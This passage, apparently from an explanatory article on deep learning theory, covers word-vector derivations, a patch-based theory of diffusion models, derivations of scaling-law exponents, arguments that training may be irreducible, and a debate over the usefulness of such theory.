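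Unlike Saxe's derivation, this one doesn't require uncorrelated inputs or aligned starting weights. One step isn't fully rigorous, because Karkada and colleagues drop some terms that shrink as the starting weights get smaller and only conjecture that a complete proof exists.

The theory was tested on 2 billion words of English Wikipedia, using the 10,000 most common words and a vector of 200 numbers for each. The table compares the trained vectors with vectors calculated directly from counts. The last column shows agreement with people's rankings of word pairs by similarity, where 1 is perfect agreement.

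| Source of the vectors | Analogies completed | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Word2vec, trained | 68.0% | 0.744 |
| Simplified loss, trained | 65.1% | 0.755 |
| Strongest modes of M, no training | 66.3% | 0.755 |
| Log table with negatives set to zero, no training | 50.6% | 0.740 |
| Log table, no training | 8.4% | 0.448 |

Building M and finding its modes took about ten minutes on a cheap graphics card, while the training runs took 12 hours.

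The log table in the last two rows comes from an older theory. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 that word2vec would reproduce the table log(Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ) if its vectors had enough dimensions. With only 200 dimensions it can only approximate the table, and they didn't show which approximation training would find. The logarithm goes to minus infinity for pairs that never occur together, so the usual least-squares approximation uses most of its capacity to fit those pairs. M avoids this problem because its entries always lie between −2 and 2.

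Two sets of vectors can get similar scores but have different structures, so Karkada and colleagues also compared their features, the main directions along which the vectors vary. In word2vec, the words closest to the first feature are personal names such as "jones" and "scott". The second feature is about government and the third about geography. The simplified model has the same three in the same order. Further down the list, the order differs slightly. For example, word2vec's eleventh feature, about warfare, is the simplified model's tenth. By the hundredth, neither model's feature has an obvious topic. Measured by overlap, the two models' features align very closely, while those of the log table with negatives set to zero align less well.

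The features also grew at about the predicted times, even though the real training used small batches and ordinary step sizes. Word2vec's own features mix slightly as they grow. In a separate test, the simplified model's clean learning steps came from the reweighting in step 3, and the Taylor expansion made hardly any difference.

This is close to what a first-principles theory should do, since every number it uses comes from the text or the program's settings. But its statistical summary of Wikipedia is large. M has 100 million entries, 50 times as many as the trained table of vectors. The theory does identify pair counts as the aspect of the text that matters. If it is right, a meaningless text with the same pair counts would produce the same vectors.

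The theory doesn't explain why those counts contain analogies. Korchinski and Bahri (2025) suggest an answer in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*. They treat each word as a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female, and assume that each attribute affects which other words appear nearby. "King" and "queen" then differ in the same way as "man" and "woman", and the difference carries over to the strongest modes. The model also explains an earlier finding that the analogies survive even when researchers delete every co-occurrence of the paired words from the text. The information is spread across all the other words that appear near "king" but not near "queen". The model agrees well with counts from Wikipedia.

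### Pictures from patches

A diffusion model is a network trained to estimate random noise that has been added to real pictures. It generates a new picture by starting with pure noise and removing a little at a time.

A network that achieved this objective perfectly would be useless, because it could only copy its training pictures. Suppose a noisy picture is *a* times a clean one plus *b* times random noise, where *a*² + *b*² = 1. The best estimate of the clean picture is an average of all the training pictures, weighted by how likely each is to be the original. Moving towards the most likely picture makes it even more likely, so generation ends with an exact copy of it. Real diffusion models sometimes copy their training pictures but usually produce new ones, so they must miss their objective in some useful way.

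Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, trace this to two properties of convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across the whole picture. One is locality, meaning that the output at each pixel depends only on a block of pixels around it. The other is translation symmetry, meaning that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, so the network can't tell where in the picture a block is. They then asked which network comes closest to the objective while having both properties, and found an exact formula. Its estimate of the clean value at pixel x is

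Σ wₚcₚ, with wₚ proportional to exp(−‖N − a·p‖²/2b²)

Here N is the block of noisy pixels around x, and p runs over every block of the same size in every training picture. The centre pixel of p is cₚ, and the weights wₚ add up to 1.

Each pixel now has its own set of weights, so distant parts of the picture can approach pieces of different training pictures, forming a mosaic. With locality alone, each piece would have to stay in its original position, and with symmetry alone, the network could only produce shifted copies of whole training pictures.

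The simplest example has two training pictures, one all black (−1) and one all white (+1), and blocks of 3 × 3 pixels. The weights depend only on the sum of the nine noisy values in a block. If that sum is 1, white gets a weight of 55% early in the process, when a = 0.1, and more than 99.9% near the end, when a = 0.9. Every pixel ends up black or white, matching the majority of its block. A huge number of pictures satisfy this rule, including one that is half black and half white, even though the network trained on only two pictures.

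The formula supplies everything except the size of the block. Trained networks use large blocks at the beginning and blocks as small as 3 × 3 at the end. Kamb and Ganguli can't predict these sizes in advance, so they set the size at each stage by comparing the formula with the trained network. In the water pipe comparison, this corresponds to taking a measurement from the pipe itself. The concession is small, because a few block sizes can't encode the thousands of pixel values in every generated picture.

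They tested the formula on two architectures, an eight-layer ResNet and a UNet, which processes a picture at several scales. The formula and the network started from the same noise, so their outputs could be compared picture by picture. The table gives the median r² over 100 pictures, where 1 is a perfect match. The last column gives the match for the ideal network that only copies its training pictures.

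| Pictures | Network | Patch formula | Copying formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | ResNet | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | UNet | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Clothes (FashionMNIST) | ResNet | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Clothes (FashionMNIST) | UNet | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | ResNet | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| Objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | UNet | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Faces (CelebA) | ResNet | 0.96 | 0.47 |
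| Faces (CelebA) | UNet | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | UNet with attention | 0.77 | 0.48 |

The copying formula does fairly well on images of clothes, presumably because many shirts look alike, so the high scores there are less impressive than those on CIFAR-10.

For the UNet's faces, a version of the formula with locality but no translation symmetry did better, at 0.90. Eyes and mouths are in similar places in every CelebA photograph, and a UNet can locate each pixel because its output there can depend on the whole picture, including the borders. The ResNet can't do this near the centre, because its output at each pixel depends on at most 17 × 17 pixels of a 32 × 32 picture. This explanation is sensible, but Kamb and Ganguli needed results from the trained networks to choose which version to use.

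The match also depends on how many steps the network takes to remove the noise. With 20 steps instead of the 150 used for the figures above, the UNet's score on CIFAR-10 falls from 0.90 to 0.82, and nobody has explained why.

The formula also reproduces the networks' mistakes. Image generators are known for drawing the wrong number of fingers, and the networks trained on clothes sometimes produced trousers with three legs. When they did, the formula produced three legs from the same noise. In the late stages of generation, each pixel's estimate depends on a block less than about five pixels wide, so parts of the picture turn into trouser legs regardless of how many legs there already are.

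Attention weakens the match because it lets distant parts of a picture affect each other, which violates locality. A UNet with attention produced some incoherent pictures that closely resembled the formula's mosaic and some coherent ones that had little in common with it. In the largest group, the network seemed to have kept a recognisable object from the mosaic and smoothed the background. Many practical image generators use attention, so the formula is at best a first approximation for them.

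A theory that included attention might apply to many architectures. Simon and colleagues point to evidence that UNet and transformer diffusion models generate nearly identical images from the same noise.

Other researchers have extended the patch formula to generators that use a fixed set of symbols instead of continuous colours. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) explains the advantage of small patches by counting. A 32 × 32 black-and-white picture can take 2¹⁰²⁴ forms, but a 3 × 3 patch can take only 512, so even a small training set covers most of the possible patches. The explanation should weaken, according to the paper, when the patches are large or there are many symbols relative to the size of the dataset, because the generator then goes back to copying.

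Kamb and Ganguli's result is unusually precise because it predicts individual pictures, not just averages. But it doesn't describe the course of training, since neither the learning rule nor the initialization appears in the formula. The formula describes the best network with the two properties and relies on training to find something close to it. It also uses all of the about 51 million blocks in CIFAR-10's training pictures instead of summarizing them. It avoids the problem of the unknown distribution because the generated pictures depend on the training pictures, which anyone can inspect.

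### The power law for the loss

For language models, no one has a formula that predicts the output word by word. The average loss is much more regular. As the number of training tokens D grows, it follows

L = E + B/D^α

where E is a floor that no amount of data can remove, B is a constant, and the exponent α sets how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks.

Researchers had seen such curves for decades, but the curves became central to the industry in 2020, when Jared Kaplan and colleagues found power laws for language models in the amount of data, parameters and computation. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues combined the number of parameters N and the amount of data D in one formula for the loss, L = E + A/N^a + B/D^α. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a company with a fixed budget can use the formula to choose between a larger model and more text.

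Kaplan's fits implied that most of any extra computation should go into larger models, while Hoffmann's implied that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) reproduced this disagreement by changing whether the parameter count N includes the parameters that represent the tokens. They also found that Hoffmann's combined formula often fits worse than separate curves for data and parameters.

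Suppose the loss floor E is 1.5 and the exponent α is 0.185. A model trained on 10 million tokens has a loss of 2.5, which is 1.0 above the floor. Training on ten times as much text multiplies that excess by 10^(−0.185), or 0.65, so the loss falls to 2.15. Another factor of ten brings it to 1.93. Halving the excess takes about 42 times as much data.

Because E, B and α come from fits to completed runs, the law isn't a first-principles result. An engineer who switches the training data from children's stories to computer code can't infer the new exponent from the old one and has to train more networks to measure it.

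Fits can also be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. In the example above, the loss falls from 2.5 to 2.15, and a fit that left out the floor would put α at about 0.065, roughly a third of its true value. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that this mistake can make exponents too small by more than a factor of two, and that some published fits have made it.

### Deriving the exponent from the text

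In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) calculate α from two properties of the training text. They assume that the model is large enough, and trained for long enough, that data is the only limit. They propose that more text lets a model use words further back.

1. Measure how correlations fade with distance. For each distance n, compare how often every pair of tokens appears n places apart with how often chance would put them there. The strongest correlation shrinks roughly as n^(−β).
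2. Find the furthest useful distance. Frequencies counted from D tokens have random errors of about 1/√D. A correlation is detectable only if it is larger than this, which gives a maximum distance of n* = D^(1/2β).
3. Measure how much context helps. The lowest possible loss for a model that uses the previous n tokens approaches its floor as n^(−γ).
4. Combine the two. If the model quickly learns to use everything within its range, its excess loss is about (n*)^(−γ), or D^(−γ/2β). The exponent is therefore

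   α = γ/(2β)

They tried this on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Text | γ | β | Predicted α |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

With the TinyStories values, ten times as much text lets a model use tokens 3.7 times as far back. This gives a reduction factor of 3.7^(−0.325) = 0.65, the same as in the example above.

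Cagnetta and colleagues then trained models in the style of GPT-2 and LLaMA from scratch on different amounts of each text. They compared the range of exponents they had predicted with the range consistent with the measured losses. For TinyStories, the two ranges overlapped for fits to as many as 10 of the first 12 points on the curve, and for WikiText they overlapped for all 8. The WikiText prediction is loose, however, because halving the excess loss takes about 65 times as much data at an exponent of 0.166 and nearly 400 times as much at 0.116.

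A stricter test plotted the loss against the amount of training data separately for each context length n. Models need more training text before they can use more distant tokens, so these curves differ greatly before rescaling. The theory predicts that they will all fall on one curve when the amount of data is divided by n^(2β) and the loss is multiplied by n^γ. They roughly did, and the match got visibly worse with values of β outside the measured range. The exception was one LLaMA model, whose curves matched best with a β of 0.6 to 0.7.

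Unlike a fitted scaling law, the formula has no adjustable constants. But only β is measured directly from the text. Nobody can count every possible sequence of 20 tokens, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from the loss of the model trained on the most data. This isn't circular, because that estimate used how loss depends on context length, while the formula predicts how loss depends on the amount of training data. Different architectures also gave nearly the same γ, as expected if γ is a property of the text. Still, the prediction requires training at least one good model first.

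The tests covered only a few tens of tokens of context. In WikiText, the correlations follow a different power law beyond about 32 tokens, so the predicted exponent should probably change once models have enough data to use longer contexts. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens and can use contexts of over 100,000 tokens. TinyStories is not quite natural data, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated the stories. WikiText is therefore the only test on human writing, and the prediction is least precise there.

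### Power laws without power laws in the data

Cagnetta and colleagues derive a power law in the loss from power laws in the text. Barkeshli and colleagues showed that the loss can follow a power law even when the data contain none. Their data came from a random walk on a network of about 8,000 points joined by about 50,000 links. At each step the walker moves to a random neighbour, and a small transformer has to predict its next move. Every point has a similar number of neighbours, and correlations along the walk fade exponentially rather than as a power of distance.

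The loss still fell as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of about 0.75. The power-law fit had an average squared error 24 times smaller than that of an exponential fit.

The formula γ/(2β) can't explain this, because there is no β to measure. Longer context doesn't help with the walks, because the next step depends only on the current point. The model improves by getting better at using that point, and Cagnetta and colleagues assume this part of learning is fast enough to ignore. They have some evidence for this assumption in language. For contexts of up to 12 tokens in TinyStories, the remaining errors shrank faster than the overall loss. So the two papers don't contradict each other, but they show that we can't infer much about the cause of a power law from the power law alone.

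Barkeshli and colleagues also simplified language in stages. They trained models on web text, then on text generated by small transformers, and finally on text in which each token depends only on the one before. The exponent for model size changed steadily as the text became simpler, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5.

That value is about three times what Cagnetta and colleagues predict and measure. The texts and training set-ups differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but part of the gap may come from how each group treats the loss floor. Barkeshli and colleagues always include a floor in their fits, while Cagnetta and colleagues multiply the whole loss by n^γ without first subtracting one, which treats the loss as if it could fall to zero. Subtracting a floor would raise both γ and the measured α, so the formula might still hold. Until someone checks this on the same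 text, it isn't clear which exponent a theory should reproduce.

### A theory of data or a theory of learning

Some sceptics say the field needs a theory of data, not of deep learning. In the cases above, the data did supply most of the content. The word vectors come from word counts, the pictures from pieces of other pictures, and the exponents from correlations in text. The sceptics can also cite the no-free-lunch theorem, a mathematical result that no learning method can do well on completely arbitrary data. Deep learning must therefore succeed because natural data have some special structure. The experiments with random labels also support this conclusion.

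Simon and colleagues, who include both Karkada and Kamb, reply that the field needs a theory of the structure in data and a theory of how a network learns it. The word-vector results support them. The log table and M come from the same counts, but vectors from the log table complete 8.4% of the analogies, while vectors from M complete 66.3%. A theorist can't tell from the counts alone which table to use. Karkada and colleagues found the better one by working out what training does when each vector has only 200 entries.

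Results on images also depend on the network as well as the data. The same training set leads to exact copies or to mosaics, depending on whether the network's outputs are local. The network matters for random walks too. A program that counted the walker's moves would have an excess loss proportional to 1/D, an exponent of 1. The transformer's exponent on the same walks was 0.75, so the data alone didn't determine it. Cagnetta and colleagues likewise expect their formula to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods, which can't learn quickly enough from long contexts.

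The sceptics have a stronger case when they point to what is missing. Theorists can measure β in a collection of stories, but nobody has derived its value from the way people write. Simon and colleagues list finding a theory of natural data as an open problem. They suspect that a small set of statistics is often enough, but they don't know which ones, or whether the set changes with the model and the stage of training. If it does, researchers can't finish a theory of data first and add a theory of learning afterwards.

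Word2vec was an easy case because pairs of words were enough. A language model predicts each word from many earlier ones, and the corresponding table grows with every word of context. For a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a table of pairs has 100 million entries, a table of triples has a trillion, and a table of ten-word sequences has 10⁴⁰, nearly all of them zero because most such sequences never occur. Karkada and colleagues conjecture that explaining language models will require a theory of how networks learn these enormous, mostly empty tables.

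## Arguments that known equations will not yield a theory

Simon and colleagues hypothesize that training follows regularities hidden by its complexity. Some other systems have equally explicit rules but no regularities that help predict their behavior. Several arguments suggest that deep learning could be such a system, or that its regularities cover too little to matter.

### Hash functions

SHA-256 is a cryptographic hash function, a short program that turns any file into a string of 256 ones and zeros. It cuts the file into blocks of 512 bits and puts each block through 64 rounds of shifting, adding and simple logic. Anyone can read the rules and print every intermediate value, but nobody has published a way to predict the output that is simpler than running the program. The designers intended small changes in the input to produce very different outputs. For example, "hello" and "Hello"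 differ by a single bit, but in hexadecimal their outputs begin with 2cf24dba and 185f8db3.

If training worked like SHA-256, the only way to find microgpt's final loss at twice the width would be to train it at that width.

SHA-256 does have regular averages. Over many files, about 128 of the 256 output bits are ones, with a standard deviation of 8, whatever the files contain. But a theory of training has to relate changes in the data, the width or the learning rate to changes in the results, and a hash function is designed to hide that kind of relation.

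The usual reply is that networks train on structured data. A network trained to predict bits of a SHA-256 hash from the hash's input should stay at a loss of log 2 (about 0.69) per bit on new inputs, the same as guessing. Networks do far better than guessing on photographs and text, so the relation between inputs and answers in that data can't be like a hash.

This reply holds for what the network learns, but it doesn't guarantee that the path of the weights follows short laws. Gradient descent also fits random labels, which have no structure.

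### How many numbers an arbitrary function needs

Roberts (2021), in *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, counts possibilities to show how much structure a learner needs. A picture with n pixels, each black or white, can take 2ⁿ forms. An arbitrary rule that sorts pictures into two classes needs a separate yes or no for each form. For 3 × 3 pictures, that is 512 answers, which allows about 10¹⁵⁴ rules, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. For 28 × 28 pictures, the size of the MNIST digits, a rule would need about 10²³⁶ answers.

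If the labels had no relation to the pictures, a learner could only memorise them one by one. Networks learn to recognise digits from 60,000 examples, so the rule linking pictures to labels must take far fewer numbers to specify than an arbitrary labelling would.

Physics has the same problem, and Roberts, a physicist, explains how physical theories avoid it. In a system of N parts, any group of parts might interact, so there are about 2ᴺ possible interactions, each with its own strength. Measuring every strength would take about as many experiments as it is possible to perform, so the finished theory would be a look-up table. Actual theories are sparse, meaning they have far fewer adjustable numbers than there are experiments to predict. The accompanying table shows how restrictions reduce the count for 100 parts arranged in a ring.

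| Restriction | Growth with N | Strengths to measure, N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2ᴺ | About 10³⁰ |
| At most four parts interact at once | N⁴ | About 4 million |
| Only neighbours interact | N | 100 |
| Every pair of neighbours interacts equally | Constant | 1 |

Roberts then looks for similar savings in neural networks. When a network's starting weights are random, its outputs for a set of inputs are also random, and they are correlated because they come from the same weights. Describing an arbitrary pattern of correlations among D inputs would take about 2ᴰ numbers. In an infinitely wide network, correlations between pairs determine the whole pattern, so about D² numbers are enough. For a wide but finite network, the first correction adds correlations among groups of four, which takes about D⁴ numbers. With 100 inputs, that is roughly 10³⁰ numbers for an arbitrary pattern, 10⁴ for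 the infinitely wide network and 10⁸ for the finite one with the first correction.

The size of the correction depends on the ratio of the network's depth to its width. If this ratio is zero, the features don't change during training, as in lazy training. If it is large, the outputs vary greatly between random initializations. Roberts concludes that successful networks have a small but nonzero ratio, and that the first correction then captures most of what matters.

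This answers the hash argument better than pointing to the data does, because it derives the simplification from the architecture and the initialization. But the simplification is only relative, since D⁴ is about 6 × 10¹⁸ for the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10. Theorists can calculate these numbers from formulas instead of measuring them, but nobody could read them all.

The count also leaves out the structure of natural data. Roberts's argument shows that this structure must exist, because networks couldn't learn without it, but doesn't show that people can describe it briefly. He writes that this structure has so far "appeared to resist any principled theoretical approach".

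### Learning rates on a fractal boundary

For a bowl-shaped loss with curvature λ, training converges when the learning rate is below 2/λ and diverges above it. *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal* (Sohl-Dickstein, 2024) shows that the boundary between convergence and divergence can be far more complicated, even for very small networks.

His networks had 16 inputs, 16 hidden units and 272 weights. In the basic version, they trained on 272 examples, with random numbers as both inputs and answers. He gave the two layers separate learning rates and tried a grid of 4,096 × 4,096 combinations, or nearly 17 million training runs, usually of 500 steps each. He coloured each combination by whether training converged, zoomed in by a factor of two and repeated this about 50 times. New detail kept appearing across scales that differed by a factor of more than ten billion.

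The Mandelbrot set, a famous fractal, comes from starting at zero and repeatedly squaring the number and adding a constant c. With c = 0.25 the numbers settle at 0.5, and with c = 0.26 they eventually grow without limit. When c is a complex number, the boundary between the two outcomes has intricate detail at every scale. Training also repeats one update many times and can settle or diverge.

The fractal dimension measures how intricate such a boundary is. It is found by covering the picture with small squares and counting those that touch the boundary. If squares a tenth as wide give 10ᴰ times as many, the dimension is D. A smooth curve has dimension 1, and a curve that fills an area has dimension 2.

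Someone who knows only which square the hyperparameters fall in can't tell whether training will converge if that square is a touched one. Improving precision tenfold multiplies the touched squares' share of the picture by 10^(D−2). The last column applies this to Sohl-Dickstein's measurements.

| Network and training | Dimension | Tenfold precision divides the uncertain share by |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth boundary, for comparison | 1 | 10 |
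| Linear | 1.17 | 6.8 |
| ReLU | 1.20 | 6.3 |
| tanh, one training example | 1.41 | 3.9 |
| tanh, batches of 16 | 1.55 | 2.8 |
| tanh, all examples at each step | 1.66 | 2.2 |
| tanh, varying the average starting weight and one shared learning rate | 1.98 | 1.05 |

In the last case, knowing the hyperparameters ten times more precisely still leaves the outcome unpredictable for about 95% of the settings that were uncertain before. Switching to aggregate statistics doesn't help, because the unpredictable outcome, whether the loss converges, is already an aggregate.

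But this happens only near the boundary, and not everywhere along it. If the first layer's learning rate is very small, only the last layer trains, so training is ordinary linear regression, which has an exact solution and no fractal boundary. Sohl-Dickstein chose by hand where to zoom, and admits that this biased the pictures. His networks are also as narrow as microgpt, and their data have no structure to learn.

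Larger networks can have the same problem. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025) reports similar boundaries, with dimensions between 1.81 and 1.98, for decoder-only transformers, the architecture behind GPT models. Engineers can't ignore the boundary, because the best hyperparameters are often close to it.

But a fractal boundary doesn't require a complicated network. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) traces it to roughness, a measure of how sharply the loss's slope changes as the parameters change. As roughness increases, the boundary becomes fractal at about the point where the loss stops being convex and starts to curve downward in places.

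For example, adding ripples h·cos(x/w) to the bowl ½x² changes its curvature from 1 to 1 − (h/w²)·cos(x/w), which is negative in places once h exceeds w². With w = 0.1, an h just above 0.01 is enough.

That is a simple law about when prediction becomes hard. Mathematicians have found similar laws for the Mandelbrot set. Mitsuhiro Shishikura proved in the 1990s that its boundary has dimension 2, although nobody can tell by inspection which side a nearby point is on. A theory of training could similarly predict approximately where the boundary is and how rough it is, without predicting the outcome of every training run near it.

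### Changing one weight

Even well inside the region where training converges, tiny changes can lead to different final weights. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps with every source of randomness fixed. At a chosen step they copied the network, changed the copy slightly and trained both on the same batches in the same order, so any difference at the end came from that change.

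They compared the finished networks mainly by the loss barrier. To find it, they calculated the loss along the straight line between the two networks' weights. The barrier is the largest amount by which this loss exceeds a weighted average of the losses at the two ends. A high barrier means training reached two separate valleys.

Networks in separate valleys of the loss can compute the same function. Suppose a network with weights b and c has output bcx and loss ½(1 − bc)². The weights b = c = 1 and b = c = −1 give identical outputs and zero loss, but at the midpoint between them, b = c = 0 and the loss is ½.

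Changing a single weight at the start of training reliably produced a large barrier. By step 125, 0.5% of the way through training, the same kinds of small change had much less effect. After the halfway point, only changes about 10% as large as the starting weights produced any barrier.

Kwok and colleagues checked whether the networks differed only in the order of their hidden units by rearranging one network's units to match the other's as closely as they could. This didn't lower the barriers. The networks' internal representations also differed, and averaging the outputs of the original and its altered copy improved accuracy more when the representations were less alike, apparently because the two networks made different mistakes.

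The copies hardly differed in accuracy. In the standard set-up, accuracy averaged 89%, with a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point, and training loss averaged 0.13, with a standard deviation of about 0.01. Accuracy stayed between 88% and 90% across eight set-ups with different optimizers, batch sizes and network shapes. The comparison between set-ups is weaker evidence, because the team chose the length of training for each set-up to bring its average training loss below about 0.15. But within a set-up, all the copies trained for the same number of steps.

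These numbers support the reply that averages can be stable when individual weights are not. They are also consistent with the small spread in accuracy that other researchers found across random seeds.

The sensitivity also doesn't look like textbook chaos, because the distance between the two networks' weights didn't grow exponentially. A wider and shallower network, larger batches and a slower increase in the learning rate at the start each made training more stable, but none removed the barriers completely.

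Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT, an older language model, from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On a task about whether a sentence answers a question, the last checkpoint led to the largest barriers but also the best accuracy, 91% compared with 84% and 89% for the earlier two. So a large barrier needn't mean worse performance. In image networks, barriers were predictably higher when the weights ended further apart, but this relation nearly disappeared in the language models. A law for the instability itself may therefore not carry over from one kind of network to another.

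### Networks that can run any program

Another argument starts from a 2020 proof by Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon that networks trained with stochastic gradient descent can efficiently learn anything that some efficient algorithm can learn from examples. For each algorithm, they designed a network and its starting weights so that training would imitate the algorithm. The updates store the examples in some of the weights, and the rest of the network carries out the algorithm's steps.

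Training can therefore behave like a wide range of programs, including some that contain a hash function. This rules out a theory that gives a shortcut for every architecture and every choice of starting weights.

Abbe and Sandon's result establishes much less about typical networks, because random starting weights almost never contain a working program. Their specially designed networks can learn the product of a large, unknown subset of inputs, each +1 or −1, but ordinary networks struggle to learn it. They also proved that their result no longer holds when training averages the gradients over large enough batches and the gradients contain some noise.

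Physics has a close parallel. In 1982 Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli showed that perfectly elastic billiard balls, started in the right positions, could carry out any computation. No simple law predicts the result of every such arrangement. The gas laws still work for ordinary gases, because molecules in a bottle don't start in those positions.

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, applies a related idea to learning in general. He calls a process "computationally irreducible" if there is no faster way to find its outcome than to run it step by step. *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024) replaces neural networks with simpler models, including grids of cells that each follow one of a few fixed rules. A program changes a rule at random and keeps the change if the result is no worse. These systems can learn to produce a chosen output, but their solutions look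 messy and seem to have no neat explanation.

Wolfram suggests that simple programs do a huge variety of things, and that machine learning works by picking out some behaviour among them that happens to fit. According to the publisher's description of his book on the subject, the field "may never yield a simple unifying theory".

The models show that a system can learn a solution that no one can explain. But they are weak evidence about gradient descent on large networks, because random changes to rules don't follow a gradient, and a grid of rules has no counterpart to the averages that simplify very wide networks. Even if the details are irreducible, other quantities could still follow simple laws. Wolfram himself holds that irreducible systems always contain pockets where shortcuts exist.

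Some results of training can already be predicted without running it in full. Karkada and colleagues calculated in ten minutes word vectors that took 12 hours to train, and companies use the losses of small models to forecast those of large ones. These examples show that not everything about training is irreducible, but they don't show how much is reducible.

An explanation can also be good without saving time. The central flow explains the average path of the weights at the edge of stability, although calculating it takes longer than training the network. The flow is still a theory in the sense that Simon and colleagues intend, even though it isn't a shortcut by Wolfram's standard.

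### Decades of work and few applications

A simpler reason many people doubt deep learning theory is that engineers hardly use it, even after decades of research. In April 2026, a researcher who posts as LawrenceC made this case in *Quick Paper Review* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. The review argues that learning mechanics has mostly produced more learning mechanics, which explains things people had already observed. The main exception is μP. Engineers told the reviewer that the academic theories hadn't been useful in their work on large language models.

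In the comments, the reviewer says that research on superposition was more productive and used much simpler mathematics. In superposition, a network stores more concepts than it has units. The research led to sparse autoencoders, which are meant to separate the stored concepts, and at least one leading AI company uses versions of them in production.

To the objection that decades of work have not produced a theory, Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning's practical success is recent, and that some of the patterns they want to explain appeared only when models became large. They add that the field now attracts many more people, including physicists and neuroscientists, and that experiments let researchers check ideas quickly. They also note that other major sciences took decades to develop.

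The history partly supports these arguments. *The paper that killed deep learning theory* describes how the random-label experiment of 2016 ended the optimism of the time. But much of the earlier effort had gone into worst-case bounds, which learning mechanics doesn't rely on, so past failure is weaker evidence about its prospects. Being newer, learning mechanics also has only a short record of its own.

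Simon and colleagues also reply that theory can help with parts of a large model before anyone can explain the whole. Besides μP, they list scaling laws, new optimizers such as Muon, and methods based on the neural tangent kernel that estimate which training examples influenced an output. Scaling laws are useful, but they come from fitted curves. Theory helped motivate Muon, yet Simon and colleagues write that it "remains fundamentally unclear" why some optimizers work better than others. It seems that theorists suggested good methods to try and researchers chose among them by experiment.

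A few days after the review, LawrenceC partly changed position in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. LawrenceC had remembered μP as largely the achievement of one brilliant person, Greg Yang, but learned on further reading that Yang had built on earlier work at Google about how signals travel through random networks.

That work is an example of cumulative theory. In a very wide network with random weights, the sums entering each layer follow a bell curve, so a short formula can track their typical size from one layer to the next. If the units are ReLUs, each layer has n inputs, and the weights have a variance of v/n, then each layer multiplies the average squared size of the signal by v/2. This average stays the same when v = 2, but when v = 1.8 it shrinks by 10% per layer, leaving less than 0.003% after 100 layers.

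Theorists could therefore predict before training which starting weights would let a signal pass through a deep network. Yang extended the method from random networks to networks in training, which led to μP. LawrenceC now accepts that at least one tradition in deep learning theory has made steady progress and produced predictions that experiments confirmed.

### How much a theory has to cover

LawrenceC thinks that learning mechanics, even if it succeeds, would be too narrow to count as a scientific theory of deep learning. It wouldn't reveal the algorithm a particular network has learned, so nobody could use it to check that a model is safe. Simon and colleagues accept this limit. They add psychology, as the counterpart to studying a model's behaviour, to their comparison with physics and biology, and they expect all three kinds of study to be necessary.

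Part of this dispute is about the word "theory". Thermodynamics is a scientific theory, although it doesn't explain what a particular valve in an engine is for. But LawrenceC also wants to know why networks with more weights than examples do well on new data, why some architectures work, and which features a network will learn. Those questions do fall within learning mechanics, and theorists have answered them only in special cases, so this objection is stronger than the one about auditing.

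*The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'* argues that classical learning theory has the wrong assumptions and aims, and that a useful theory will probably build on singular learning theory. This approach studies how much of the space of weights produces nearly the same function.

Suppose f(x) = abx, where a and b can each lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The product ab is within 0.01 of zero for about 5.6% of the choices of a and b, but within 0.01 of 0.5 for only about 0.7%. Functions approximated by a larger share of parameter choices may be easier for training to find, and they are often simpler.

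Commenters on LawrenceC's second post disagree about how much singular learning theory explains. The theory describes Bayesian learning, which averages over every possible setting of the weights, whereas gradient descent follows a single path through them. One defender expects researchers to narrow this gap, but agrees that showing good predictions are possible doesn't explain why they happen.

A commenter on the original review took the lack of applications to mean that most of the complexity may lie in the data, so that even a good theory of training would not explain the best language models. Physicists have found that almost any collection of molecules can behave like a gas, but the force needed to break a piece of metal depends on the details of that piece. A language model's abilities may likewise depend on the details of its data.

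The commenter also gave an example of what a theory of data should do. Writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but it isn't clear how researchers could work that out if they could only calculate the loss on each task.

LawrenceC replied that the failure of one theory doesn't show that another will work. There may be no adequate explanation in either the data or the training process. The learner matters too, since no amount of data would let a rock generalise. The review rightly puts the burden of proof on those who predict a broad theory, though it doesn't prove that such a theory is impossible.

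### If AI finds the theory first

The last objection Simon and colleagues consider is that AI will understand itself before people do, so people have little reason to work on the problem. They reply that theory is already useful and will become more so. They also argue that AI is unlikely to solve deep learning theory suddenly and on its own, and that breakthroughs are more likely to come from human scientists working with it. They add that some people will have to oversee AI systems, and that a theory people can read would help them do so.

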